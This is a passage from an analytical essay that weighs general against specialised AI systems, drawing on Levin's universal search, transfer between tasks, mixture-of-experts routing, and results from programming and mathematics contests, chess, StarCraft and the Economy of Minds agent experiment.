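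The answer depends on how much structure important tasks share, and the paper supports its view with examples rather than a measurement. Its main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which greatly improved on earlier methods. AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but not how well a broader system would have done with the same protein data and a larger budget.

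The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Those two tasks probably share very little, but other pairs, such as translating French and translating Italian, share a great deal. The paper also allows that a broad system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. Some large language models already route each piece of text to a subset of their parameters. With this exception, the argument is about how to organise a general system internally rather than whether to build one.

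### Levin's universal search

Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines left open how a system would find the right program. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that finds it for any problem whose answers a computer can check. Factoring a large number is such a problem, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. Levin's method tries all programs at once, but gives shorter ones more time:

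1. In round $k$, it runs every program of up to $k$ bits. A program of $l$ bits gets $2^{k-l}$ steps.
2. It checks every answer that the programs produce and stops when one is correct.
3. If none is, it starts round $k+1$, in which each program gets twice as many steps.

Suppose that some program of $l$ bits would solve the problem in $t$ steps, including the check. It gets enough time once $2^{k-l}$ is at least $t$. If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, all of those in round $k$ together take at most $2^k$ steps. Adding up the rounds gives a total of at most about

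$$4 \times 2^{l} \times t$$

steps, apart from the overhead of running many programs side by side. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest. The factor $4 \times 2^l$ depends on the program's length but not on the size of the problem, so the search is slower than the fastest program only by a constant factor.

If any method solves the satisfiability problem in polynomial time, Levin's search already does, at least for formulas that some assignment makes true.

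The constant factor makes Levin's search useless in practice. It is about 4,000 for a program of 10 bits and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ for one of 100 bits, which is shorter than a line of ordinary code. If the 100-bit program runs in a microsecond, Levin's search could take $10^{17}$ years, roughly ten million times the age of the universe.

So no theorem rules out a single method that solves every problem of this kind almost as fast as the best specialist, if we ignore a constant. The general method takes longer because it has to find the right program. A specialist skips this search because its designers or its training has already supplied the program. Partial knowledge also helps, since each bit of the program known in advance halves the search.

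A general searcher doesn't have to repeat the full search for every problem. Suppose it finds the 100-bit program, stores it and gives it a new 5-bit code. The factor for later problems of the same kind falls from $5 \times 10^{30}$ to 128. The new code takes up 1/32 of the search time, so every other program becomes only about 3% slower. This is amortisation again, since one long search shortens many later ones. It saves nothing if each new problem needs an unrelated program, the same condition the resource argument depended on.

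Levin's work also suggests a way to fix a weakness in universal intelligence, which can't be computed because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. His computable alternative, *Kt*, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that takes a very long time to run no longer counts as simple. Legg and Hutter suggest *Kt* as a possible basis for a practical test, and note that the C-Test already uses it to rate the difficulty of letter sequences. In that test, continuing a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9.

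The requirement that answers be checkable excludes much of what people want from a general agent. Pfister and Jud observe that for most problems in the physical and human world, nobody can test a solution before using it. A doctor can't try every treatment on a patient and keep the one that works. Leike and Hutter's two-door example is an extreme case, since the first wrong choice is permanent. In such cases an agent has to rely on what it has learned elsewhere, however much computation it has.

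### What each side would have to show

To use the no-free-lunch theorems against general agents, one would have to show that the tasks come close to the uniform case, with shuffled versions about as likely as the originals. This looks hopeless for human tasks. The resource argument has better prospects. Its supporters could train single systems on more and more tasks and measure the resources needed to match a specialist on every one. If those resources grow almost in proportion to the number of tasks, or if adding new tasks keeps damaging performance on old ones, the tasks share little and the case for specialists is strong.

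Supporters of general agents need to show more than Turing-completeness, because Levin's search has the same theoretical reach but in practice would never finish. They would have to name a range of tasks and show that one system can learn new tasks from that range with a practical amount of data and computation. As Chollet's definition implies, the new tasks should be ones the developers didn't prepare the system for.

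Specialists would still be useful even if a general system matched their answers. If the general system takes 100 times as much computation per answer, training a specialist saves computation overall on any task that comes up often enough for the savings to exceed the computation used in training.

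## General and specialised AI systems compared

Comparisons between general and specialised systems can answer three different questions:

- *Best performance*: which kind of system has reached the higher score, whatever resources it used?
- *Performance at equal compute*: which kind scores higher on the same budget for training, run time or both?
- *Cost per use*: which kind takes less computation or money for one more answer, once training is over?

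Competitions usually measure only best performance. Robot experiments sometimes hold the training budget fixed, and they also show how learning one task affects another.

### When tasks help or harm each other

Suppose one network learns two tasks. A training step for task 1 moves the network's parameters against the gradient of that task's loss, with step size $\alpha$. If the step is small, the loss on task 2 changes by about

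$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\alpha\, \nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and the step for task 1 also lowers the loss on task 2. This is called *positive transfer*. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative, and the step raises the loss on task 2, which is called *negative transfer*. For example, in a network with two parameters, gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5, so a step for either task also lowers the loss on the other. With (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, and a step for either task raises the loss on the other.

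Robot researchers have found positive transfer several times. *RoboColosseum* (2026) cites the RT-X models of 2024, which performed better when their developers pooled demonstrations from different robots. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect for reinforcement learning with *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training on more tasks also improved performance on tasks outside the training set, and it mattered how the tasks varied as well as how many there were. These results show that the tasks share structure, but the general policy may still perform worse than a specialist on all of them.

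*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) comes closer to a comparison at equal compute. It trained ten specialists for 1,000 updates each, with each specialist learning to handle a different object with a robot hand. It also trained a single policy on all ten objects for 10,000 updates, the same total, with the same observations, reward and network settings. The specialists succeeded in about 94% of their final trials on average, while the joint policy succeeded in 56.0% at the end of training.

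Negative transfer could explain this difference, but so could capacity, because the specialists had ten networks in total and the joint policy had one. Another general policy, trained on the specialists' successful attempts, succeeded 68.3% of the time, which was better than joint reinforcement learning but 26 percentage points below the specialists. This gap probably overstates the performance lost to generality, because the specialists had examples of human movement and information that a real robot couldn't measure, while this general policy had only a real robot's sensor readings.

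The difference was much smaller in *Being-H0.5* (2026), which tested policies on real robots. Specialists did best overall, but the general policy came close and did better in several settings where the tasks overlapped heavily. Without broad pretraining, the specialists still learned something useful, but the general policy became much worse and fell behind its specialist counterpart. Broad pretraining seems to teach in advance what the tasks have in common. The strongest specialists also had this pretraining, so they were general models given further training on a narrow job.

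Model size probably matters as well. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained several kinds of policy on 300 simulated tasks, and the one with the least capacity, Diffusion Policy, did worst. However, the larger models were also pretrained on other data, so this test can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. It also included no specialists, so it doesn't measure how much performance a policy loses on any one task by covering all 300.

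Specialising a general policy can cause negative transfer. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) starts with a policy trained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tunes it on a new one. The policy improved on the new task but got steadily worse at the others. It also failed to handle small variations of the new task, such as a different camera angle or object position, although the original policy contained knowledge that should have helped. With too much fine-tuning, it began to do worse even in the situations it was trained on. A specialist made this way can therefore need little training and do well on its own test, but fail when conditions change slightly.

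### Mixture-of-experts routing

Developers can reduce interference by giving one system separate parts for different inputs. In a *mixture of experts*, some layers of a network contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

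Here $x$ is the network's internal description of the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that output. Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers don't normally assign one expert to French and another to chess, and an expert's speciality doesn't have to match any subject people would recognise.

Only the selected experts run, so the computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, which is much smaller than the total. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active.

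Goldfeder and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models only seem general and owe their best performance to the specialisation of their experts. That may be partly right, since training on tokens sent to one expert doesn't disturb the parameters of another. But routing would be useful even if tasks never interfered, because it cuts the computation per token in the Nemotron models to about a tenth of what using every parameter would take. Goldfeder and colleagues don't measure the benefits of reduced interference and reduced computation separately.

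### OpenAI's contest system and its successor

The best-known case for general systems comes from competitive programming, where contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the reasoning model o1, its contest version o1-ioi, and the later general model o3.

The contest version was built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and then added a strategy designed by hand:

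1. Engineers split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into the same group.
3. A scoring formula ranked the groups, with penalties for programs that failed tests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for people, starting with the hardest subtasks.

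On Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their contest results, each part of the specialisation helped:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The extra training added 134 points to o1-ioi's score, and the hand-built strategy added another 407. Without that strategy, o3 then beat the complete system by 510 points. At the IOI, o1-ioi had scored 213 points out of 600, while o3 scored 395.64 on the same six problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The model had also learned some of the engineers' methods on its own. When an answer was hard to check, it often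 wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two.

This is good evidence about best performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of generality. The later model, o3, had much more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the IOI problems also had more recent training data. OpenAI ran that test after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. The paper doesn't report the total computation for either system, so the two can't be compared at equal compute. OpenAI also didn't test o3 with the old strategy or with extra contest training, either of which might have raised its score further.

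The comparison between o1 and o1-ioi is cleaner because both start from the same model, and the specialised o1-ioi won easily. Together, the results suggest that specialising a model gives it an advantage over general models of the same generation, but that a better general model can soon erase that advantage. A company deciding whether to build a specialised model should therefore estimate how long the advantage will last as well as how large it is.

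### A small model trained for one job

A specialised model can be more efficient than a general one even if its best performance is lower. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano for programming contests. They first trained it to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed every test, to produce Nano-CC. They also trained the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra with a shorter course of imitation alone, which produced Ultra-CC.

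They measured the following scores on the IOI problems of 2025, as a percentage of the available points and with one attempt at each problem:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, general | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC, specialised | 48.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, general | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, specialised | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general (wrote the training solutions) | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% |

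Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's score and raised it above that of a general model with 18 times as many active parameters. Imitation accounted for 24.8 of the 26.8 points gained. Nano was already a mixture of experts, but its internal routing evidently left room for further specialisation. On best performance, however, both specialised models scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2.

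On a rough comparison from these figures, Nano-CC also outperforms the general Ultra at equal run-time compute, unless its answers are many times longer. Nano-CC needs about an eighteenth of Ultra's computation per token, and it scored higher both with one attempt and when each model made 200 attempts and kept its best result on each subtask.

When training is included, Nano-CC must give more than 1.2 million answers before it uses less computation than DeepSeek-V4-Flash would, if each training solution took about as much computation as an ordinary answer. A popular programming service may easily reach that number, but a team that enters one contest a year may never reach it. The fine-tuned robot policy lost some of its ability at other tasks. Ficek and colleagues report results only for programming contests, so they don't show how much ability Nano-CC lost elsewhere.

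The larger specialist improved more with extra attempts. Ficek and colleagues let both models revise their programs over five rounds, with feedback from the contest's scoring system and 50 submissions per problem. Ultra-CC, the larger model, began slightly behind Nano-CC, with 344 points against 361, but finished with 502 against 468, both above the gold threshold of 438.3. A small specialist may therefore be the better choice for answering many questions once, and a larger model for working on a few questions at length. The comparison gave both models the same number of attempts but did not equalise their compute.

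### Programming and mathematics contests in 2026

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during that year's IOI, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 GPUs. To write more programs in the time available, the team compressed the model's numbers. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times faster.

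They also added a final round designed for the contest, in which the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and ran them on test inputs to choose among them. Without this round, the same model averaged 521.72 points over five later runs, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The round therefore made little difference, if any. But every run used a model fine-tuned for programming, so the results don't show what a general model would have scored.

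A system can also run a general model inside a specialised procedure. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose parameters anyone can download. Their program generated many solutions with the model, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and chose what to submit. Anyone who claims that a general system won gold should therefore specify whether the procedure was also general.

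OpenAI's system at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 used a simpler setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI researcher described it as one model, comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that let it use more computation. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. It also won the division for open-ended optimisation problems, where an OpenAI model had come second a year earlier. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the organisers had picked an optimisation problem meant to suit people.

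OpenAI has said that it didn't train its contest systems specifically for each competition, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check this. OpenAI also sponsored the event. The problems differ from year to year, so the improvement on 2025 is hard to quantify. The result shows that a general model can beat the best human programmers in a contest. No specialised AI system competed, so the result doesn't show whether one would have done better with the same computation.

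Mathematics has followed a similar course. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold level without full marks. In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote announced perfect scores, according to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that. RedNote said the organisers had marked its model's solutions and nobody had helped the model during the test. The models received the problems after the students had finished. Infostart reports nothing from either company about how much of the training was specific to mathematics or how much computation the answers took. The scores are therefore evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence that general training was enough.

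### Chess engines, game bots and protein folding

Chess engines are still the clearest case for specialised systems. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that plays chess and explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Queen contains a network taken from the engine Leela Chess Zero. This network processes the position, and a small language model turns its output into a move and an explanation.

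| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network inside Queen | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Queen's language model without the Leela network | 514 |

By the standard Elo formula, Queen would score about 16% of the points in a match against Leela, the specialised network it contains. Queen also needs more computation per move, because it runs both the network and a language model, which contributes the explanations. Without Leela, the language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. That rating is weak evidence of how well the leading language models play, because it belongs to a small model separated from a part it had learned to rely on. A leading model could also run a chess engine as a tool if the rules allowed it, but its rating would then mostly measure the engine.

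General models can also write specialised programs. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave leading language models one hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but these won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit held the models back. On the other hand, the games used simpler maps than real tournaments do.

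In this test, the language model writes a program once, and the program then plays any number of games without it, which is a form of amortisation. The cost of generality therefore comes mainly from writing the program, not from using it. That cost varies a great deal between models, since GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, a system specialised for proteins. They accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *bitter lesson*, the observation that methods which use more computation tend to overtake those built on expert knowledge. But they distinguish knowledge of a field from specialisation in it. They argue that future developers may need to know less about proteins, but that their systems would still benefit from training only on proteins. This is plausible, but they cite no comparison that would test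 it. A general agent that called AlphaFold would match its accuracy with a little extra computation, without having learned anything about proteins itself.

### The Economy of Minds experiment

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether an agent with every tool would displace specialists that compete with it for work. All their agents use the same language model, whose parameters never change. The agents differ only in their prompts, tools, bids and wealth. They share out the work as follows:

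1. A prompt asks the model, separately for each agent, whether that agent should act in the present situation.
2. Among the agents for which the answer is yes, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that its action earns. An agent can therefore profit by preparing a situation in which others will pay to act.
4. Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and those with negative wealth disappear. Altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones take the free places.

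In one test, the agents answered financial questions about companies using four tools. Each specialist could use only one tool, and Qi and colleagues then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one and stayed there, while two kinds of specialist grew to about five to eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' prompts coming to contain precise rules for one job, while the generalist's filled up with vaguer instructions for many.

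This evidence concerns how to divide instructions and tools, not whether developers should train specialised networks. Every specialist was a general language model with a narrow prompt. Nobody trained the model, so there couldn't be negative transfer between tasks, where training steps undo one another. The number of agents is also an indirect measure. It depends on which agents earned money under these auction rules and doesn't measure whether the group answered more questions correctly without the generalist.

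Qi and colleagues compared groups of specialists with a single agent that had all the tools. On the financial questions, the groups averaged 52.5% and the single agent scored 45.0%. Part of that difference could be because the groups had revised their prompts over 30 training tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, the paper's main result is 57.0% for the group and 51.9% for the single agent. But 57.0% was the group's best run, and its average was 43.9%, lower than the single agent's score.

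In a chip design test, agents built on a general language model outperformed DOSA, a method made for this kind of problem. The task was to arrange a neural network's calculations on a chip to reduce a combined measure of energy and delay. A group of specialised agents reduced it to 39.3 and a single agent using the same language model to 43.1, compared with 80.2 for DOSA. DOSA dates from 2023 and the language model is much newer, so part of the difference may reflect three years of progress.

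The market also makes more calls to the language model each time it is used. With ten agents, each step takes ten short calls to find out which agents should act, plus the call that produces the action. A single agent with all the tools needs only the action call.
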